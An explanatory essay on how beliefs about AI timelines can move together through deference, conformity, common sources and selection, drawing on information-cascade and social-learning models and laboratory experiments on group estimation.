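# Herding, deference and information cascades in beliefs about AI timelines

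## Timeline beliefs and the ways they can come to agree

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when a stated level of artificial intelligence will arrive. People often report only the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Some forecasters instead forecast transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

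Timelines have shortened a great deal since 2020. In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Among AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

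Forecasters' timelines may have moved together because each forecaster looked at the same advances in AI and drew the same conclusion. Forecasters may also have listened to each other or relied on the same few models and essays. The difference matters to anyone who treats the number of people holding a view as evidence for it. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who report a timeline have worked one out, and that everyone mistakes everyone else's views for independent ones when they all come from perhaps ten people. Clarke had no count to support the figure of ten. But if something like this is true, a person who hears "the 2030s" from fifty acquaintances has much less evidence than it seems.

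### What a single year leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as its expert panel's median year for AGI, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the probability of that agreement at 80%. The experts therefore give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, and their chance reaches 50% somewhat later. They also put a quarter of their conditional probability before 2039, or about a 20% chance overall. Someone planning a career has as much reason to care about that 20% chance as about the median year.

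Readers can also mistake a forecast's mode, the single most likely year, for its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. The median should be later than the mode when a distribution has a long tail, as this one does because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can always take decades more. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a member of the team wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. None of them gave 2027 as their median, as a reader might have assumed from the title.

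Timelines also depend on which event is being forecast. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, though the two sound nearly alike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first system with some capability and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people with different events in mind can name the same year and still disagree about the pace of AI progress, or name years a decade apart and still agree about it.

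### Who states timelines

Machine-learning researchers give timelines in surveys, some with thousands of respondents. They know the technology, but few have practice in forecasting. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine the predictions of many volunteers. The outcomes they predict must be checkable, so they are often easier to achieve than AGI as most people understand it. Model builders derive dates from explicit assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, a 2020 model for the funder Open Philanthropy, projected when available computing power would match benchmarks drawn from biology, and gave a median of around 2050. The heads of AI companies also state timelines. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. People in the AI safety and effective altruism communities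 (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) share timelines on forums and in conversation, and some choose their work based on them.

These groups overlap a good deal. Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts Sarma and colleagues review, also commented on the review. This isn't improper and probably improved the review, but it means that a survey, a model and a policy paper can look like three independent views when the people who produced them have been talking to each other throughout.

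### Impressions, all-things-considered views and deference

An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, giving no weight to other people's opinions. Some writers call it the inside view. An *all-things-considered view* is what the person believes after also taking those opinions into account. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to a 2008 blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that it had no accepted term. In a post on the same forum, for example, Max Daniel put the chance of transformative AI this century at about 20%, after telling readers that he was generally stating independent impressions.

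The label matters because listeners combine the numbers they hear. Suppose Ann studies the evidence and arrives at 2044, while Ben arrives at 2032. Ann respects Ben, so she splits the difference and tells Carol "2038". Ben tells Carol "2032". Carol averages the two and gets 2035. If Ann had reported her own impression of 2044, Carol would have got 2038. Ben's reading of the evidence now makes up three quarters of Carol's estimate, though Carol thinks it makes up half. This is *double counting*, treating several reports that rest on one source as if each were separate evidence. It was reasonable for Ann to listen to Ben, but the error arose because she didn't tell Carol she had.

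*Deference* means moving towards someone's view because they hold it, without judging their argument. It can be total, as when one takes a doctor's word for a diagnosis, or only a small adjustment. People defer epistemically when they think the other person is better placed to know. They defer to authority when a job or an agreement calls for it. For example, an employee may plan a project around AGI in 2030 because the director chose that date, even if they don't believe it. The employee may well come to believe it, because directors often do know more than their staff and because it is hard to remember that the date was an assumption after working on it for a year.

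People get most of their knowledge by deferring to others, so deference is not bad in itself. It causes problems when people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Those at the end of the chain cannot question whoever had the idea, and a change of mind at the start takes time to reach them. People also lose track of how many others worked the question out for themselves. By contrast, when a whole group openly defers to one named report, everyone can see that it is doing so. Clarke therefore asks people to say how they got their number, and offers sample explanations from imagined speakers who would normally just give a year. One put personal guesses into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought and got 2030. Another adopts Cotra's dates because she seems to have thought about the question the most.

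Being persuaded is different from deferring. If Ben explains why he expects 2032, and Ann examines his reasoning and finds it good, her independent impression has changed, but it is still her own, since it need not form in isolation. One rough test is whether Ann would have changed her view as much if a stranger had made the same argument. Another is whether she would keep her new view if she heard that Ben had since changed his mind without saying why.

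Ann may not know the answers. A commenter replying to Clarke describes the usual case, in which someone gives technical reasons why AI is so many years away, and the listener believes they are weighing those reasons but is really using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The reasons have also been filtered before the listener hears them, since the speaker may have left out counterarguments and something led the listener to this person rather than to a sceptic. Another commenter recalls finding Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of dangerous AI sensible on first reading it, but mostly deferring to Yudkowsky after noticing how much cleverer he was. The EA Forum entry records a related difficulty that the economist Robin Hanson raised in 2009. If one person has just looked a fact up in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers doing so years ago, it is unclear whether to call what they hold an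 impression or a belief. Hanson's point was that indirection comes in degrees, which seems right, since nobody measures everything personally. Ann's report to Carol is still a bad one, because impressions and beliefs can be distinguished by degree.

### Five explanations for views that move together

**Forecasters can come to agree because they respond to the same public evidence.** In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts for fully automated coding earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They cited evidence that anyone could look up, mainly new models' results on a test by the evaluation group METR. The test measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. The forecasters are also colleagues who share a forecasting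 model, so the public evidence may not be the only reason their forecasts moved together.

**Deference.** A newcomer hears that a respected researcher expects AGI by 2035 and gives 2035 as their own forecast. If many newcomers do this in turn, the result can be an *information cascade*, in which each person rationally follows earlier choices and ignores their private evidence, so later choices add no information.

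**Pressure to conform.** A new employee might privately expect AGI in 2050 but say "mid-2030s, maybe" at lunch, having noticed that colleagues treat dates like 2050 as a sign of not having understood the problem. The employee's belief has not changed. Pressure can also push a group away from someone's view. Another commenter under Clarke's post describes "anti-deference", in which people expect AGI sooner because a critic they do not respect, such as Gary Marcus, expects it later.

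A **common source** is a model, dataset, essay or adviser on which many forecasts rest. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and named the METR estimate as the biggest influence. Mowshowitz describes many other people revising their timelines after the same publication. If METR's figure is too high, these forecasts are all too early. Forecasters call this tendency to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions *error correlation*. It lowers the *effective number of forecasts*, which is the number of independent forecasts that would carry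 as much information as the correlated ones.

A **selection effect** arises whenever people who already hold a view are more likely to join a group, stay in it or be heard. Suppose half of a hundred graduates expect AGI around 2035 and half around 2060, and AI safety work attracts eighteen of the first half and two of the second. A poll of those twenty would find 90% agreement on 2035, even though none of them had influenced another.

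*Herding* is any process in which people's stated views move together because they observe each other. Deference and conformity are both forms of herding. Relying on a common source is not necessarily herding, since two people can use the same dataset without having heard of each other.

| Explanation | Spread of views | Timing | Confidence | Reversals towards later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same public evidence | Narrows only as far as the evidence settles the question | People move soon after the evidence appears, in no fixed order | Grows with the evidence | Prompt, when new evidence points that way |
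| Deference | Narrows around a few trusted people | Trusted people move first and the rest follow | Grows with the number who agree, even if the evidence stands still | Followers turn back some time after those they follow |
| Pressure to conform | Narrow in public, wider in private | Follows changes in what the group rewards | Higher in public than in private | Rare while dissent is costly, then sudden |
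| Common source | Narrow among its users, wider elsewhere | Users jump when it appears or changes | Inherits the source's error bars, and overshoots if users take each other for confirmation | Users turn back together after a correction |
| Selection | Narrow inside the group, wide outside | The average shifts as people join and leave | Looks high inside the group, where few members disagree | Those who change their minds tend to leave |

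Several of these usually operate at once, so a single episode can fit more than one row. The METR estimate, for example, is both evidence and a judgement by a few people with access that outsiders lack. Mowshowitz asks why so many forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. They may have deferred to a messenger they liked better. An explanation at least as good is that companies have more reason to exaggerate their progress than an outside evaluator does, so the estimate gave forecasters new information. It also didn't bring everyone into agreement, as Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under one half.

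In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the same team's earlier model had, although forecasts had generally moved towards earlier dates since 2020. This reversal counts against simple conformity, but it doesn't show whether the team members were responding to new evidence or relying on a common source. People who share a model will all revise their forecasts in the same direction when the model changes.

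Selection is easier to check, because researchers can follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. On a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9, the experts' average expectation rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. New recruits cannot explain these increases, because the same people answered both times, although those who stayed may differ from those who dropped out. The question was about AI's impact rather than the date of AGI, so it bears on timelines only indirectly.

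### Why agreement alone settles little

When people's timelines shorten together, that does not prove herding, because they may be responding independently to the same evidence. Forecasters did have a shared reason to shorten their timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, was a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Results like these would have given people reason to revise their timelines even if they had never discussed them with each other.

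Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates deserves more trust because it appears across independent methods: surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models. Yet they also warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This warning weakens their argument, because forecasts made by different methods are not necessarily independent. A survey respondent and a Metaculus user may both have read Cotra, in which case their forecasts reflect the same opinion.

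Herding also does not make a belief false, since a copied forecast is as accurate as the original. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public did worst, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Someone who had adopted a company leader's view in early 2025, without understanding the reasons for it, would have been more accurate by this scoring than someone who had adopted the superforecasters' view. The scoring covers short-range questions about benchmarks and revenue, so it is weak evidence about who is right on AGI. Many readers had accused Todd's March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of uncritically accepting the hype of AI executives, but the numbers it gave for the end of 2026 turned out to be too cautious.

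## Theory of when people copy each other's beliefs

Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled how sensible people can reach a shared mistake by copying one another. The models are simple enough to work through by hand, and they make different predictions about what copying looks like from outside, which makes them useful for judging timelines. Abhijit Banerjee published one in 1992 about diners choosing between two restaurants. The easiest version to follow is in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992).

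### A line of people with private evidence

Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Both answers start out equally likely to be right. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's evidence. Each hears all the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Everyone wants to be right, and nobody gains anything by agreeing. When the evidence a person knows of is evenly balanced, they go with their own piece.

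Ann speaks first and has only her own evidence, so her answer shows everybody what she saw. Suppose she says yes. Ben speaks next. If his evidence also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, it exactly cancels Ann's, and he breaks the tie by going with his own evidence and saying no. Either way, his answer shows what he saw.

If Ann and Ben disagreed, their evidence cancels and Carol is in the position Ann started from. If they both said yes, Carol says yes even if her own evidence points to no, because yes still leads by two pieces of evidence to one. She would have said yes whatever she had seen, so Dan learns nothing from her answer. He has the same two informative answers to go on, so, like Carol, he says yes whatever his own evidence, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and it starts as soon as one answer leads by two.

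Carol is right to ignore what she saw. Each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 7 to 3. After two yeses, the odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. Carol's contrary evidence brings them back to 7 to 3, or 70%, so yes is still her best answer.

To find how often the line goes wrong, we can consider people two at a time. Both have correct evidence with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both have misleading evidence with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases, their evidence conflicts and the next pair starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins sooner or later, and it is wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is only 1.3%. Once a cascade begins, additional people add no information, so even a line of a million people goes wrong about 16% of the time.

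If 101 people had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about once in 77,000 tries. People deciding in a line, however long, do barely better than a pool of five, which is right 84% of the time. This happens even though everyone reasons correctly, and those who join the cascade are right more often than they would have been alone.

The figure depends on what people do in a tie. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, so Ben's yes may come only from the toss, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%. In their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that under the coin-toss rule the people in line never get even half of what they could gain by pooling their evidence, however good it is.

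A slightly better-informed leader makes the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If Ben's evidence conflicts with Ann's answer, he no longer sees a tie, so he defers to her. So does everyone after him, and the whole line is right 71% of the time instead of 84%. The survey cites an old remedy from the Talmud, in which judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow their elders. In AI forecasting, by contrast, newcomers have usually heard what the best-known forecasters think before forming any view.

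Cascades are also fragile. However many people join, a cascade rests on the evidence of only two, and everyone in it can work that out. One public piece of evidence, no better than what each person holds privately, is enough to make people start using their own again. The 1992 paper cites a possible real case involving 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. None of them planted a new hybrid seed in 1945, but 60% did in 1947 because it yielded three times as much. In 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The example is doubtful because the taste of a food is more than a small piece of evidence.

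The paper's calculations on public news are more helpful. If each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, a line of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one equally good piece of evidence becomes public along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten. AI forecasters get new models and test results every few weeks. If those results are clear evidence about when AGI will arrive, a mistaken cascade about timelines should not last for years. It could last if the results are hard to interpret, because ten announcements may then amount to less than one good piece of evidence.

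### Why numbers can prevent a cascade

The cascade depends on people giving only a yes or a no, but forecasters usually give a year or a probability. Suppose the same people instead state the chance of AGI by 2035. Ann's evidence points to yes, and she says 70%. Ben's also points to yes, and he says 84%. Carol's points to no, and she says 70%. Dan can now infer Carol's contrary evidence from the drop, which he couldn't do when she gave only a yes or a no. The 101st person's number would reflect all 101 pieces of evidence, almost as if everyone had pooled them. In Ho Lee proved in 1993 that rational people converge on the truth in this way if they can state their views precisely enough.

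However, the available answers must be finely graded. The 2021 survey considers people who can choose only among evenly spaced probabilities and are penalised by the square of their error. If each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time and the options are 0%, 50% and 100%, Ann picks 50% whatever she saw. Her penalty is then 0.25, whereas choosing the extreme her evidence favours would give an average penalty of 0.30. Ben learns nothing from her answer, so he and everyone after him also pick 50%. Having five options reduces the typical long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if each piece of evidence is right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three, because 50% is still the closest option to 51%.

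Most people's evidence about AGI a decade or more away is probably closer to weak than strong, and people round their forecasts when they state them. Someone who would put AGI by 2035 at 52% says "about even", and someone whose median has moved from 2034 to 2033 still says "early 2030s". If everyone's evidence is weak and everyone rounds, their stated forecasts can leave out all of that evidence.

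Many decisions that people base on AI timelines are yes-or-no decisions. A student who sees ten friends leave their courses for AI safety work can't see how probable each friend thought short timelines were. Any of them may have thought 30% or 90%, and some may have left because the others did. The cascade model therefore fits career and grant decisions better than it fits published forecasts.

In Banerjee's version, cascades occur even though people can choose any point on a line. They earn a reward only for choosing exactly the right point, so adjusting someone else's answer slightly is pointless. This would apply to forecasters who cared only about naming the exact year, but few do.

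Effort is a more serious obstacle to learning. The models so far assume that looking at the evidence takes no effort, but working out a timeline can take weeks. Suppose looking takes each person in the yes-or-no line at least a little effort. If Ann looks, her answer is right 70% of the time. Ben's evidence could at most tie with hers, which would leave him no better off than copying her, so he copies her without looking. Everyone after him does the same, and the whole line's answer depends on Ann's evidence alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in their survey that finely graded statements do not solve this. People stop looking once the shared view is good enough that a little more accuracy isn't worth the effort. Asking the person ahead for their reasons doesn't solve it either if asking takes any effort, since at some point it becomes easier to copy the answer.

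This is the most plausible way cascade theory applies to timelines. It fits Clarke's suspicion that few of the people who report a timeline have worked one out. The shared view isn't necessarily bad, because where people give numbers it can become fairly accurate before the research stops. But the shared view will rest on much less research than you would expect from the number of people who hold it.

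### Losing count of repeated opinions

In the cascade model, everyone knows who is copying whom. If a hundred people go one after another into the same restaurant, a fully rational passer-by concludes that about two of them had evidence in its favour. Eyster and Rabin (2010) rightly doubt that real people reason this way, since most of us would be far more impressed by a hundred diners than by two.

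DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, assume the opposite, that people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. Suppose the odds on some claim are even, and one forecaster finds evidence that favours it by 3 to 1. Three others, who have no evidence of their own, repeat the conclusion. A reader who knows this should put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. A reader who treats the four as independent sources multiplies four 3s together and gets odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%.

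Double counting leads to larger errors when the people passing on a belief also double-count what they hear, which is the case Eyster and Rabin study. Suppose Ann has evidence that favors a claim 3 to 1, and nobody else has any. Ben hears her and says 3 to 1. Carol treats Ann and Ben as separate sources, multiplies their odds and says 9 to 1. Dan does the same with the 3, 3 and 9 he hears and says 81 to 1. The next person says 6,561 to 1, although Ann's evidence is still all that any of the five has.

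Even when each person has evidence of their own, the earliest evidence dominates. The person in position *t* counts their own evidence once and that of an earlier person, in position *s*, 2^(*t*−1−*s*) times. The tenth person therefore counts Ann's evidence 256 times, which is half of the total weight. If Ann happened to be misled, even unlimited good evidence from later people may not correct the error.

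Unlike a cascade, this error does not depend on people giving coarse answers. Eyster and Rabin simulated people who state exact probabilities and whose evidence can be of any strength, conditions under which rational people always reach the truth in the end. People who made the error became fully confident of the wrong answer about 11% of the time, and the tenth person's probability was above 95% or below 5% in 99.7% of cases. Starting from even odds, a rational person has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of something false, whoever they listen to, so a cascade cannot be both very confident and often wrong.

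Eyster and Rabin assume that people ignore copying altogether, which they say is extreme. Bohren (2016) studied people who know that some others are copying but may misjudge how many. If they badly underestimate the number, they can grow more and more confident in the wrong answer. If their estimate is roughly right, they reach the truth. If they overestimate it, they never settle, because they dismiss a long run of agreement as copying and then change their minds when a few people dissent. A reader who has learned that AI forecasters all copy one another could make this last mistake and dismiss independent agreement as well as copied agreement.

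It is hard to calculate how much to discount a crowd's behaviour. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that fully rational people would imitate others only to a limited extent, and would often move away from what some earlier people did, because so much of the crowd's behaviour is redundant. They doubt that people can do this, and someone hearing timelines at a party has even less information than someone watching a restaurant queue.

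People discuss timelines with the same friends and colleagues again and again, rather than passing them down a line, and adjust their own a little each time. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) models this process. Everyone starts with an independent, imperfect estimate and then repeatedly takes a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. The paper proves that a large crowd reaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

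A hypothetical example shows how the condition can fail. Dana, a famous forecaster, expects AGI in 2030, and a hundred other people have estimates that average 2050. In each round, the others each move halfway towards Dana's estimate, and Dana moves halfway towards their average. They all end up at 2040, so Dana's original opinion counts for as much as the other hundred combined. They would still end up at 2040 if there were ten thousand others. If everyone had given every estimate equal weight, the original group would have settled at about 2049.8.

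Golub and Jackson also find that how quickly a group approaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is right. After a few rounds, the group around Dana would agree to within a year or two, and an outsider might think the evidence had settled the question.

In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, a person's influence also depends on both how well connected they are and how accurate they are. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues qualified this in a laboratory test, *Influential listeners* (2012), which found that people who listen to many others also gain influence. In Golub and Jackson's model everyone starts with an estimate, but many people have none. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that the group's final view may then reflect only a fraction of its evidence. Each forecaster's weight depends roughly on how many people are closer to them in the network than to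 any other forecaster, and on how well connected those people are. Newcomers to AI safety seem to fit this model, since their first timeline is likely to be that of whoever introduced them to the subject.

*A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000) adds that people may act as if those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with useful information. A researcher whose friends all work at AI companies would then wrongly treat the friends' related opinions as independent and mistake their average opinion for the field's.

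In 2019, the organisers of a series of questions on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, offered up to $800 in prizes for work on information cascades, partly to protect AI safety and policy from them. One organiser was building a forecasting site for AI and feared that new forecasters would rely too heavily on the crowd's current estimate. The organisers used "cascade" for any case in which people update on each other's beliefs without passing on the reasons, until the belief seems to have much more evidence behind it than it does. This is closer to losing count of the independent evidence than to the economists' cascade, in which confidence stays modest. In their example from medicine, hundreds of papers citing one another had come to treat a claim about a muscle disease as common knowledge, without any new evidence for it.

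One prize-winning reply argued that copying could not be the main problem in forecasting. Organisers of a large tournament had made the crowd's average more accurate by pushing it further towards 0% or 100%. This works when forecasters hold different evidence and are each too cautious on their own, but it should backfire when they have been copying each other. Another participant answered that later data suggested the improvement had been a fluke. The exchange left the question open, and in any case the tournament asked about events a few months away, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

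### Reputation and the wish to stand out

People in all these models say what they believe. In a 1990 paper, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein instead described managers who copy earlier managers to improve their own reputation for ability. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguished this theory from their own for that reason. Scharfstein and Stein's key assumption is that able people tend to see the same thing, because they are all looking at something real, while less able people see noise.

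A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to agree can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all read the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and the others guess at random. Nobody knows who is able, including the forecasters themselves. An employer asks Ann and Ben whether AGI will come by 2035 and assumes that both answer honestly. If they agree, the employer's estimate that Ben is able rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%, because at least one of them must have been guessing.

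Ben looks less able if he disagrees with Ann and is right than if he agrees with her and both are wrong. The employer puts the chance that he is able at 47% in the first case and 53% in the second, so Ben does better to repeat Ann's answer whatever he thinks. The incentive may be even stronger for AGI forecasts, because it will be years before anyone can check the answer, and until then an employer can judge forecasters only by whether they agree.

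Forecasters can also gain by being different. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in a 2006 paper on professional forecasters that contests that reward only the best forecast lead people to exaggerate whatever sets them apart. Suppose a hundred forecasters all think there is a 50% chance of AGI in the early 2030s and a 10% chance of AGI in the 2040s, and those who name the right period split a prize. If ninety-nine say the early 2030s, the last forecaster can expect 0.5% of the prize by agreeing and 10% by being the only one to say the 2040s, and so would pick the 2040s despite sharing the others' beliefs.

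A contributor to the LessWrong series described a milder form of this, in which entrants in forecasting tournaments give a number slightly beyond the crowd's, much as a bidder offers a dollar more than the last bid. If others take that number for an honest opinion, they may move towards it, so one person's wish to stand out can lead others to copy.

People's incentives to agree or disagree with others about AI timelines depend on their audience. A junior employee has reasons to give timelines similar to those of colleagues. Someone writing for the public may attract more readers with a startling date, and a well-known sceptic may lose an audience by moving towards the consensus. A person can face both pressures, and so agree closely with colleagues on a date that outsiders find extreme.

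### Signs to look for in timelines

A cascade in the economists' sense should show up more in what people do than in their forecasts. Many people would make the same career choice despite privately holding mixed evidence, and they would not become more confident as others joined them. A modest piece of public news could lead many of them to reverse that choice. This fragility distinguishes cascades from conformity enforced by penalties, which becomes harder to shift the longer it lasts, according to the 1992 paper.

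If people don't account for repetition in what they hear, their confidence in a claim should grow with the number of people repeating it, and well-connected forecasters should have more influence than their accuracy warrants. The models by DeMarzo and colleagues also imply that opinions on many separate subjects will line up along a single scale. Someone's AI timeline would then predict their views on, say, open-weight models or a pause in AI development better than the arguments linking these subjects could justify.

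*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from the principle that rational people cannot expect new information to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If someone gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, their best guess of the figure they will give next year should also be 40%. Eyster and Rabin show that people who count the same evidence more than once break this rule. Their shared view tends to rise further when it is above 50% and fall further when it is below. A researcher could look for this drift across many forecasts of fixed events as a statistical sign of double counting.

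Medians are less suitable for the test because a forecaster may reasonably expect to push the median back slightly in most years, when nothing dramatic happens, and to bring it forward a long way in a few. The long run of shifts to earlier dates since 2020 doesn't prove much either, because Todd's scoring suggests that real surprises contributed to some of it.

To detect reputational herding, researchers would need to compare the same people's signed and anonymous forecasts. If people herd, their signed forecasts should be more alike than their anonymous ones, especially when their jobs depend on the opinion of those who have already spoken. Where people gain by standing out, signed forecasts should be further apart than anonymous ones. If a group has incentives both to conform and to stand out, the effects may roughly cancel, and the signed forecasts would then be about as spread out as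 honest ones.

Evidence about timelines counts against the extreme version of losing count, under which people should have become nearly certain and the earliest opinions should have persisted. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are far from certain. Early forecasters, such as Cotra and the Metaculus users of 2020, gave dates that are late by present standards, and people who had only amplified those dates would still be near them. Forecasts have since moved by more than a decade, so forecasters either responded to new evidence or began following different people.

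## Experiments on groups that see each other's estimates

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model in the laboratory in 1997. In each round they secretly picked one of two urns. One held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. They heard the earlier answers but did not see the earlier draws, and each earned $2 for a correct answer. In 56 rounds, the earlier answers leaned far enough towards one urn that they could start a cascade. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, and some settled on the wrong urn.

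Other economists doubted that the students had reasoned their way into these cascades. When a student's own ball matches the earlier answers, reasoning correctly and simply trusting the ball lead to the same answer. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran an experiment to tell the two apart and found that following one's own evidence explained the answers much better than correct reasoning did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and found that fewer than 10% of their 227 participants could make the necessary deductions.

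If AI forecasters are this stubborn, pure cascades about timelines should be rarer than the theory implies, and each new answer should reveal more of the speaker's own evidence. A run of identical answers doesn't prove there was a cascade, since later speakers may have their own evidence for the same answer. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two cases by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. A survey of AI timelines could similarly ask respondents for both their usual answer and the one they would give if they set aside other people's views.

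### Guessing in company

The urn game allows only two answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich for numerical answers instead. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. On two questions they learned nothing about each other's answers, on two they saw the group's average after every round, and on two they saw everybody's answers. They earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each answer close to the truth and nothing for agreeing.

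When the students could see other answers, their own moved much closer together, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers. If the truth lies exactly in the middle of twelve guesses, six fall on each side. Seeing other people's answers cut the number on the smaller side by about one. An official who used the range of answers to judge where the truth lay would therefore have been more likely to miss it. The students also gained confidence, compared with the questions they had answered alone.

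This took very little influence, since nobody spoke, argued or claimed to be an expert. Even the students' first answers, given before they saw anyone else's, seem to have varied less when others would see them, mostly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students may have felt uneasy about being far from the rest. The finding was incidental, but if it is right, people start to conform as soon as they expect others to see their answers.

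Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that seeing other people's estimates can also make a group more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online to guess things like the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In some groups of forty, each person saw the average answer of four neighbours. In others, one person in the centre saw the average of everyone else's answers, and the rest saw only the central person's. Control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the error of each group's average, in standard deviations of the first guesses.

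| Who saw what | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw other answers | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyone saw four neighbours | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose guess lay towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose guess lay away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Where everyone had four neighbours, the group's average improved in 12 of 13 trials. It improved because people close to the truth tended to revise their estimates less than people far from it, even when their neighbours' answers were equally distant from their own. The average therefore moved towards the estimates of the more accurate members.

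In groups with a central person, the outcome depended on whether that person's first guess fell on the same side of the group's average as the true answer. It did in 30 of 57 cases, about what chance would produce. People who did well on one kind of question were hardly more likely to do well on another. Over dozens of questions, a central person's good and bad guesses partly cancel out. This can't happen when a field gathers around one forecaster on the arrival of AGI, because that is only one question.

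### Why the verdicts on accuracy differ

In both experiments, people's answers moved closer together. The results differ on whether the groups became more accurate, and group size probably explains much of the difference. Becker and colleagues ran simulations based on the Zurich data and estimated that experiments with groups of twelve would miss an improvement like theirs more than half the time, while experiments with groups of forty would detect it more than 80% of the time. The Zurich groups' error did fall slightly, so their result is better read as no clear improvement than as proof that there was none.

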